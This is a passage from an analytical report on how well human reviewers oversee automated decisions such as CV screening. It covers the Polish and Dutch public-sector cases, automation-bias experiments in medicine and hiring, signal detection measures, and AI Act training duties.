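An employer can partly fill this gap by designing the job well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into work design, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make suitable intentions more likely, although it can't stop someone who means harm. Sterz and colleagues add that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed. A recruiter, for example, might be told each month which of the applicants she moved to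 interview were hired, so that she learns whether her judgement was good and sees some point in using it.

The four conditions are weak as a legal test because their definitions depend on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", which Sterz and colleagues deliberately left vague to suit many settings. An inspector could agree with every definition and still not know whether four minutes per CV is enough. The conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight is failing. Each one is necessary, so an employer that doubles its training budget still won't have effective oversight if overrides never reach the email program.

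### When officials have the final say

Poland's employment service shows what can happen when staff have formal authority and little else. In 2014 the government introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, each with its own range of help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, reports that staff in almost 350 towns and cities collected 24 pieces of information about each person. Some of it came from an interview with fixed answers, including 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. The system then calculated a profile, which the clerk could accept or refuse.

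The choice had serious consequences. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Those in the third often had a chronic illness, a disability or an addiction, and job centres had little to offer them in practice. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived people of a right of appeal. A clerk was therefore almost the only safeguard against a wrong profile.

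Early statistics suggested that clerks overrode just under one result in 100. According to AlgorithmWatch, this was most often because they lacked the time to consider a decision in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned it.

Accuracy is unlikely to explain such a low rate, because in the government's own evaluation 80% of local job centres concluded that the system should change, and 44% found it useless in their daily work. Clerks may also have disagreed more often than the official rate shows, since practice varied between offices and some decisions may have been adjusted to suit what the unemployed person wanted. At the official rate, recruiters in the CV example would override 80 rejections a month. Even if every override were correct, 320 of the 400 wrong rejections would remain.

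The ministry wanted clerks to have the final say, but it also wanted offices to make decisions in a more standardised way. These aims conflicted, because a clerk who often overrode the system would have made decisions less standardised. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. After Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

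Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, returned to the Polish system with a mixed-methods study. She argues that earlier research had concentrated on the cognitive limits that make people rely too much on automation. Her study identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that shape oversight. This makes nominal review look more like an organisational failure than a personal one, since more vigilant clerks would still have had the same queue and the same supervisors.

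In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials lacked the information they needed to check a model's risk scores. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay benefits, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The authority had used the model to score applications, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. They could open the file but couldn't check the reasons for the score, and a high score may itself have made an ordinary file look suspicious. The model was only one cause of the harm, as officials also applied the rules so strictly that a small error could cost a family its entire benefit.

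### Who takes the blame

If the 30-second reviews come to light, the employer can point out that a trained recruiter approved every rejection. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that the person nearest to an automated system tends to take the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control over it. She calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, much as part of a car collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

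Sterz and colleagues help explain why such blame is misplaced. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A recruiter with 30 seconds to review a CV had no epistemic access to its second page, so she isn't responsible for missing what was on it. Whoever set the 30-second limit may well be responsible. Their account allows several people to share responsibility, although they caution against applying it directly to legal liability.

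In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accuse organisations of using language about human involvement to put a system in the best possible light, much as greenwashing does with environmental claims. They cite Ben Green's argument that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and shirk accountability for the harm. They also describe how an EU proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. That gave companies a reason to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did.

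Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the reviewer has on decisions and what evidence shows it. If the reviewer has no evident effect, they consider the claim of human review likely to be humanwashing. This is a little too quick, because an employer may have good reviewers and never have measured their effect. But an employer that advertises human review as a safeguard is making a factual claim, and it is fair to expect evidence. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that the guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR likewise rule out "fabricating human involvement".

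A common argument for naming overseers is that people take more care when their name is on a decision. This is plausible, since a recruiter who expects to explain her decisions has a reason to open the CV, and if nobody is named, nobody may feel obliged to. Sterz and colleagues hypothesise that accountability could make overseers more attentive, but they warn that it may also cause stress. It may also discourage overseers from overriding the system if they must file a report only when they disagree with it.

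Naming someone as an overseer may also not be enough to make them feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on the oversight of a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. The finding doesn't establish that participants with a choice were more careful.

The reply is convincing only where the named person could have acted differently. A recruiter can reasonably answer for her decision on a CV if she had four minutes to read it and the power to put the candidate through to interview. The employer's records should also name the manager who decided how much time she got, since that manager could have decided differently too.

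## How often human reviewers catch automated errors

Competent recruiters with enough time and full authority can still overlook a wrong recommendation. Researchers have tested how often this happens in hiring, lending and, most often, medicine. Their results are hard to compare because some figures cover all decisions and others cover only the cases in which the system was wrong.

### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

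Suppose a recruiter in the CV example reviews all 8,000 recommended rejections in a month. She flags 200 of the 400 wrong rejections and 380 of the 7,600 correct ones. Her hit rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that she catches, is 50%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly flags, is 5%. Of her 580 flags, 34% are real errors.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the reviewer's work. She reached the right answer on 200 of the 400 wrong recommendations and 7,220 of the 7,600 right ones, or 92.8% of all 8,000. A colleague who accepted every recommendation without opening a CV would score higher, at 95%, but catch none of the errors.

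The reviewer's flags correct errors for 200 applicants but also lead to 380 mistaken overrides, so they do more good than harm if missing an error is more than 1.9 times as harmful as a mistaken override. If an override only leads to an extra interview, missing an error is easily more than 1.9 times as harmful.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for flagging

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separately measures how well reviewers distinguish wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they flag outputs. Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker apply the theory to the oversight of inaccurate and unfair outputs in a 2024 paper that Laux and Ruschemeier cite.

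The theory assumes that every recommendation leaves the recruiter with some amount of doubt. Wrong recommendations produce more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap. A right rejection of a polished CV may look suspicious, and a wrong rejection of a badly formatted one may look fine. In the simplest version, the doubt in each group follows a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between their averages in standard deviations:

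d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. Since z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.05) = −1.64, the recruiter's d′ is 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. Someone who flagged recommendations at random would have equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of zero.

The threshold is the amount of doubt at which she flags a recommendation. If her manager tells her to be more suspicious of the software, she may lower it. She then catches more errors but also flags more correct recommendations, because some of those also cross the lower threshold. Her sensitivity is 1.64 in every row of this table.

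| Readiness to flag | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught, of 400 | Right rejections flagged, of 7,600 | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 31% | 1.6% | 123 | 121 | 50% |
| As in the example | 50% | 5% | 200 | 380 | 34% |
| More suspicious | 69% | 13% | 277 | 958 | 22% |
| Very suspicious | 90% | 36% | 360 | 2,723 | 12% |

In the third row, the recruiter catches 77 more errors than in the second but also makes 578 more mistaken flags. To catch more errors without making more mistaken flags, she needs better evidence. With a d′ of 2.5 and the same 5% false-alarm rate, she would catch about 320 of the 400 errors. Giving her time to read the second page of a CV might achieve this, while a warning on her screen might only lower her threshold for flagging.

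### Hiring and lending professionals

The experiment closest to the CV example comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Commission has publicised its finding on gender bias. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages.

First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also played a game in which they received a loan of 100 units. The loan grew to 300, and they chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict from personal characteristics who would do well at the sums and who would repay most. A "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

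Finally, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. HR professionals chose whom to hire to do the sums, and bankers chose whom to lend money to. The professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. About a third worked without AI, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's.

The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. These professionals still followed it about as often as the others followed the fair model. Neither group followed its model much. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

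| Average result of the chosen applicant | No AI | With generic AI | With fair AI | Always following generic AI | Always following fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums completed (HR) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| Units repaid (banking) | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 | 119.8 | 114.9 |

Without AI, the professionals chose applicants no better than chance, and access to AI did not improve their choices. They still rated their confidence at about 3.3 on a four-point scale. The advantage of always following the AI is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, acknowledges that the researchers didn't test the models on a separate set of applicants, which can make a model look better than it is.

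These figures show how often people followed advice, not how many errors they caught. A high override rate can look like independent judgement even when the reviewer has no ability to find errors. Suppose a recruiter overrode 45% of the recommendations in the CV example regardless of whether they were right. She would reverse 180 wrong rejections and 3,420 correct ones. Her hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be 45%, so her d′ would be zero.

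Even the AI's weak influence changed who participants chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. Advice that changes only a few choices in a hundred can have this effect if it always shifts them in the same direction, and an individual professional who ignores most of the advice has no reason to notice the effect.

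Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, and not automation bias. An earlier summary by EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre's policy design team, describes the overseers as having "largely ignored AI advice". The researchers add that participants overrode the fair model to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. However, participants' stated preferences affected their choices by the same amount with a fair model, a generic model or none, so the AI neither increased nor reduced the effect of those preferences.

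HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington résumé-screening simulation in which participants selected candidates for 16 occupations with help from racially biased AI recommendations. Their choices followed the AI's bias. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal subconscious prejudice, but this doesn't show whether they got better at recognising biased recommendations or followed fewer recommendations of every kind.

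### When the advice is wrong

In the classic experiment on automation bias, published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, they were more likely to miss it than students without the aid. They also followed wrong instructions from the aid that other instruments contradicted. Skitka and colleagues' explanation is that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. *Black Box Warning* quotes this explanation in a discussion of AI in infectious disease medicine.

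Medical researchers have since measured the effect with professionals. The EDPS briefing cites the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale, with the system's suggestions in view. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

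| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers had a d′ of about zero and very experienced readers about 0.8, counting a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion as a hit and an incorrect rating despite a right suggestion as a false alarm. This scoring is somewhat harsh, because a reader may have noticed that the suggestion was wrong and then chosen another wrong category. The gap between the columns also overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, since right suggestions presumably helped. But even the most experienced readers usually gave a wrong rating when the suggestion was wrong.

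Physicians did about as badly in a study with co-authors at Johns Hopkins University. Their accuracy was between 85% and 93% when the AI's advice was right and between 24% and 26% when it was wrong, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*.

Radiologists resisted wrong advice more often in another study, in which researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI system's advice to make it wrong but plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports that radiologists who saw the advice first followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36.1%). Those who made their own reading first changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Hiding a recommendation until the recruiter has made a provisional decision may therefore help little.

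*Black Box Warning* cites a more encouraging study of real patients, in which software had wrongly read electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians caught the error in about three-quarters of the cases, but 10% of all cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

| Task | Cases in which wrong advice did not prevail | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 19.8% | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
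| Diagnosis with explained AI advice | 23.6% to 26.1% | Applied Radiology |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 45.5% | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| Radiology, advice shown first | 63.9% | AuntMinnieEurope |
| Radiology, advice shown after a first reading | 66.1% | AuntMinnieEurope |
| Electrocardiograms in patient care | About 75% | *Black Box Warning* |

The studies define success differently, so the order of the rows is only a rough guide. If recruiters' hit rates fell within this range, they would catch between 79 and 300 of the 400 wrong rejections each month. That range is too wide for planning, and the studies' hit rates all come from medicine.

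Percentages with different denominators measure different things, even when they sound similar. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites an older study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. If that 6% is a share of all cases, including those where the advice was good, it doesn't mean that clinicians resisted 94% of the wrong advice.

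### When people and AI do better together

A reviewer can be misled by some wrong outputs and still do better with the system than without it. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians to look for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury, on MRI scans of 200 ligaments. Each clinician worked both with and without AI. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Accuracy also varied less between clinicians, with the standard deviation falling from 13.1 percentage points to 1.9.

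Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians still made when using the AI, which is not the same as the share of the AI's errors they accepted. The AI prevented many more mistakes than it caused. If each clinician diagnosed all 200 ligaments, the average number of mistakes fell from about 26 without the AI to about seven with it, and about three of those seven involved automation bias.

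Wang and colleagues then found a range of scores in which the AI's output was more likely to mislead clinicians. They proposed withholding the AI's diagnosis in that range and estimated that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, or between one and two mistakes per clinician. They calculated this from existing results and had not yet tested the new arrangement with clinicians. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, have since explored a similar strategy to protect patient groups for whom a model is less accurate. In the CV example, the software would send doubtful applications to a recruiter without a recommendation, so that she couldn't defer to one.

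AI assistance does not always bring a gain like the one for knee scans. At the Technical University of Munich, five radiologists read chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients, once without AI and once with each of four commercial products. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that none of the products consistently improved accuracy and some led to more false-positive findings.

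Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation from an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. The radiologists mistakenly gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. For example, a radiologist who sees a shadow and suspects pneumonia may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, although the AI may have reacted to the same shadow. Unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues think most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance. Employers can't simply do the same with job applicants, because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated rejections.

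The broadest evidence on combined performance is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. They pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Measured against the better of the two, performance tended to improve where people were better than the AI and to fall where the AI was better. It also fell on tasks that involved choosing between options, while results were significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

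This pattern makes sense if a person who knows more than the AI about a subject can also tell when to ignore it. A person who knows less has little basis for choosing which outputs to reject, so her overrides will often make the results worse. For an employer, the relevant comparison is therefore between its recruiters and the software on a particular kind of judgement. The software may be better at finding a required licence in thousands of CVs, while the recruiters may be better at recognising that a "materials coordinator" ran a warehouse, so their review should help most with the second kind of judgement. The forensic face examiners also brought a different kind of skill from the algorithm's, and averaging their ratings with those of the best algorithm gave better results than the algorithm alone.

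The system's relative skill can also vary with the person using it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The accuracy of their biopsy recommendations barely changed with AI assistance, from 69.8% to 69.2%. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, whose scanning determines which images the AI receives. Five patients are far too few for a general conclusion about the product, but the range shows why a supplier's single accuracy figure may not hold for every customer.

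### Advice from language models and advice with reasons

Language models can give advice in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it identified did not test the idea directly.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast imaging simulation in which trainee radiologists were shown wrong risk estimates from a language model. The trainees' accuracy in grading the images did not fall significantly, but their decisions about what to do next got worse. In 19.4% of the cases they graded correctly despite the wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong grade with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

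A reviewer can recognise the facts correctly and still follow the system's wrong advice. For example, a recruiter might write that an applicant's eight years of relevant experience meet the requirement, then accept the system's rejection anyway. An employer that checked only whether recruiters had read the CV properly would count this review as a success.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. AuntMinnieEurope reports that explanations reduced both kinds of error in the experiment with altered advice. In the Johns Hopkins study, physicians given image-specific explanations trusted the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was right. In a third experiment, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians in 13 US states short case descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. When a deliberately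 biased AI advised them, the clinicians were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them.

### People who follow advice selectively

Officials don't necessarily defer to software more than to a colleague. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

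In the second experiment, participants followed the advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, regardless of who gave it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants and took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair. They suggest that the affair had made officials more aware of discrimination by algorithms.

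These results are good evidence that people don't automatically obey machines, but weaker evidence that they make good reviewers, because someone who trusts software and human experts equally may trust both too much. Selective adherence could also do more harm than uniform deference. Suppose the CV-screening system wrongly rejects 200 women and 200 men. If recruiters catch only 20% of the errors about women, because those errors fit their expectations, and 60% of the errors about men, they catch 40% overall, but 160 women remain wrongly rejected compared with 80 men. An employer that calculated only the overall rate would miss this difference.

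### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In the CV example, one recommended rejection in 20 is wrong. When a recommendation looks doubtful, it is still quite likely to be right, so even a conscientious recruiter has reason to let many doubtful ones through. Signal detection theory shows how strong this effect can be. The threshold that minimises the total cost of her mistakes, measured in standard deviations above the average doubt that a right output produces, is:

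threshold = d′/2 + ln(R × C) / d′

R is the number of right outputs for each wrong one, C is how many times as bad a false alarm is as a missed error, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the result for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.64 who treats both mistakes as equally bad (C = 1).

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 21% |
| 30% | 62% | 9% |
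| 5% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 2% | Below 0.1% |

The reviewer's ability is the same in each row. With errors at 5%, as in the CV example, she would catch 67 of the 400 errors and wrongly override 34 correct rejections. Missing the other 333 would not mean she was lazy, because flagging more rejections would increase her total number of mistakes.

If the employer decides that a missed error is ten times as bad as a mistaken override, C falls to 0.1 and the best threshold is much lower. The reviewer would then catch 267 errors but also mistakenly override about 856 correct rejections.

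This calculation assumes an ideal reviewer who knows how often the system fails. Actual recruiters may shift their threshold less, or may stop checking after a hundred correct recommendations in a row. White and colleagues raised a similar concern about passport fraud.

Real errors are rare, which is a reason to distrust high hit rates from experiments. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the first ten, and the study that altered radiologists' AI advice used the same share. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false-positive AI finding. Researchers need many errors to get a measurable result from a few hours of a specialist's time. But a participant who often sees bad advice has more reason and opportunity to become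 suspicious than a recruiter who sees it once in 20 cases.

A better system can therefore make its reviewer look worse. If the supplier reduced the wrong recommendations from 400 to 80, or 1% of the total, the ideal reviewer in the table would catch about two of them. Her hit rate would fall from 17% to 2%, but the number of applicants still wrongly rejected would also fall, from 333 to 78. Employers should look at the number of uncorrected errors as well as the hit rate.

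### Expertise, time and warnings

The mammogram results show that experience helps, but it more often reduces automation bias than removes it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study on collapsed lungs, notes that junior doctors gain the most from right AI advice and are most vulnerable to wrong advice. Experienced doctors can benefit too, and emergency medicine specialists in the study improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. Wang and colleagues found automation bias at every level of expertise. An employer that assigned the review to its most junior recruiters to save money would see the largest improvement on the 7,600 right recommendations and probably the worst results on the 400 wrong ones.

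Reviewers are particularly weak at catching errors in hard cases. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review of AI in medical imaging, describes a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on difficult cases. We would expect this if people rely on the system more when they are unsure of their own judgement. This is a problem for oversight because a case that is hard for the reviewer, such as an unusual CV for a recruiter, may well be hard for the software too.

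Hua and colleagues found that time pressure increased people's reliance on the system in their face-matching experiment. In the Munich study, AI assistance made radiologists faster but no more accurate. If AI also helped recruiters finish early, a manager might raise their daily quota, and they would lose the time they could have spent on doubtful cases.

Telling people that a system is unreliable offers limited protection. The same imaging review cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, knowing that the discriminatory model could lead them to discriminate didn't make participants follow it less. A general warning doesn't help a reviewer judge a particular case. "Check the dates on two-column CVs" is more useful than "the AI may make mistakes"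 because she then knows where to look.

### From the laboratory to daily work

Participants in an experiment know that someone is studying them, and they usually work for a few hours at most. They don't have a supervisor pressing them to clear a queue, and nobody loses a job or misses a diagnosis because of their answers. The HR professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned about €6 on average and chose people to add up numbers, so their professional experience was of little use. Their poor results may reflect that task more than their ability to recruit for ordinary jobs.

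Reviewers could catch a higher or lower share of errors in their daily work. A recruiter can phone an applicant or ask the hiring manager what a job title means, and Agarwal and colleagues' finding on contextual information suggests that such knowledge is valuable. Clinicians treating patients also have the medical history and further tests, which may be one reason they caught most of the misread electrocardiograms. But a recruiter may review CVs every day for two years, see very few errors, and rarely learn which of her decisions were right. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained about this lack of feedback.

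Experiments also simplify the system. In the mammogram study, the researchers made up the suggestions that radiologists believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore treats the results as evidence of how people respond to supposed AI advice, and warns against applying the percentages to products in use. Real software makes its own kinds of mistakes, which may be easier or harder to spot than invented ones.

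Field research would answer some of these questions, but employers seldom share their records. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the University of Washington study, told HRD that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy and sensitivity. The records would also be incomplete, because they show what happened to hired applicants but almost nothing about how rejected applicants would have performed.

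Measuring a hit rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which is a further problem in hiring, though not in knee scans. Laux and Ruschemeier regard the question of which outputs are wrong as unsettled for an important subset of oversight tasks. An employer would have to convene a panel, see how often its members agree, and treat the cases they disagree on separately. It could then measure its recruiters' hit rate at the workload and error rate they actually face, for instance by planting known errors among their cases.

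## Training overseers to notice anomalies

Experience and general warnings gave reviewers only limited protection in the experiments on wrong advice, so employers need more effective training. The AI Act contains two separate training duties. Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to all providers and deployers, whatever the risk of their systems. Article 26(2) will require trained overseers for high-risk systems, starting on 2 December 2027 for CV screening. A course could satisfy Article 4 without making recruiters any better at finding the 400 wrong rejections.

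### Article 4 before and after the Omnibus

The original Article 4 took effect on 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced it on 27 July 2026.

| | Original Article 4 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
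| Level for each person | "Sufficient", with no definition | No guarantee of any specific level |
| Duty of the Commission and member states | None in the article | Support organisations, with practical examples from the Commission |

Both versions cover staff and anyone else who operates AI systems on the organisation's behalf, such as contractors. Both require the organisation to consider what these people already know, the context in which the systems are used and whom they affect.

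Recital 8 of the amending regulation attributes the change to reports from stakeholders that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy didn't suit all types of provider and deployer. It also cites data showing an additional compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have gone further and left it to the Commission and member states to encourage literacy. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus, a German platform that offers free AI courses, welcomed the final version as a pragmatic adjustment that kept the duty in place.

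The recital's reasons are open to criticism, because it gives no figures for the burden and the weaker duty applies to large employers as well as small ones. The original wording was also less strict than the recital implies, since "to their best extent" already made it a duty of effort. An authority can still fault an employer that does nothing, but would find it harder to fault one that shows everybody a 30-minute video. The employer can answer that the video supported the development of AI literacy and that nobody had to reach any particular level.

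*AI literacy*, guidance from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that Article 4 requires no certificate, standard course or AI officer. It recommends keeping training records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

### Why a general course is not enough

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence and training, and what is necessary depends on the system they oversee. A recruiter who takes a general course might learn how machine learning works and that software can discriminate, but not that her employer's system misreads two-column CVs or how to pause the rejection emails. An overseer needs all three stages of the training that the Bundesnetzagentur suggests, which starts with a basic understanding of AI, moves on to the AI that the organisation uses and finishes with training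 for particular roles.

A trial with doctors suggests that general AI training can fall short. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

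Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

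The trial had no untrained group, and doctors without the course might have done even worse. But after 20 hours of instruction that included critical evaluation, these doctors were still vulnerable to wrong advice that they were free to ignore.

### A training programme for the CV example

An 18-hour programme for the employer's recruiters, slightly shorter than the doctors' course, could look like this:

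| Step | Exercise | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and known failures | Study the supplier's instructions and examples of misread CVs | 2 hours |
| Normal output | Learn the usual range of the figures on the dashboard | 1 hour |
| Independent judgement | Decide 40 past applications before seeing the recommendation | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Practice on failures | Review 45 recommendations, 15 of them wrong, with feedback | 4 hours |
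| Override and stop | Carry out both on test applications | 1 hour |
| Entry test | Review 100 recommended rejections that a panel has judged | 6 hours 40 minutes |

Training five recruiters would take 90 hours in total and cost €2,700 at €30 an hour. Those 90 hours are about a sixth of the time the employer needs each month to spend four minutes on each of 8,000 CVs.

### Known failures and normal output

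The trainer's job is to turn each limit listed in the supplier's instructions into a quick check. For two-column CVs, a recruiter could compare the employment dates that the software extracted with those on the page. The check should be quick because people defer more when an output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A recruiter who needs ten minutes to confirm a suspicion will probably skip the check.

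Recruiters also need to know how much the figures vary when nothing is wrong. On an average day the system recommends rejecting 400 of 500 applicants. If each applicant independently has an 80% chance of rejection, the daily number of rejections has a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about nine, and should fall between 382 and 418 on about 19 days in 20. Real figures vary more, because a vacancy for a surgeon and one for a cleaner attract different people. Once the system has enough past data, the trainer should use that to work out the normal range instead.

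Suppose 50 of the 500 applicants use two-column CVs, and the system normally rejects 40 of them. A software update makes this layout unreadable, and the system rejects all 50. The daily total rises from 400 to 410, well within the normal range, so an overseer who watches only the total would see nothing odd. The figure for two-column CVs is a much clearer signal, because if the chance of rejection were still 80%, the system would reject all 50 only about once in 70,000 days.

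The experiments on training don't show how much this groundwork helps, because every participant received it. In two of them, students spent hours learning to find faults by hand before they used the automated aid. Without that practice, they probably couldn't have recognised a wrong diagnosis.

### Judging cases before seeing the recommendation

In this exercise a recruiter reads an application, records a decision with a reason, and only then sees what the system recommended and what a panel decided. The 40 applications must include some that the system recommended for interview, because if she knows they all come from the rejection queue, she knows each recommendation before reading the application. Eight recommendations for interview and 32 for rejection would match the system's usual ratio.

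The best-known evidence comes from research on "cognitive forcing", or designing a screen so that people have to think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. The designs made participants ask for the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or make their own decision first. They reduced over-reliance significantly more than showing an explanation with each recommendation did.

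The designs that most reduced over-reliance were also the ones participants liked least, so an employer can expect complaints, and poor ratings from recruiters aren't a good reason to drop the exercise. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more, so recruiters who don't may need more feedback to gain as much.

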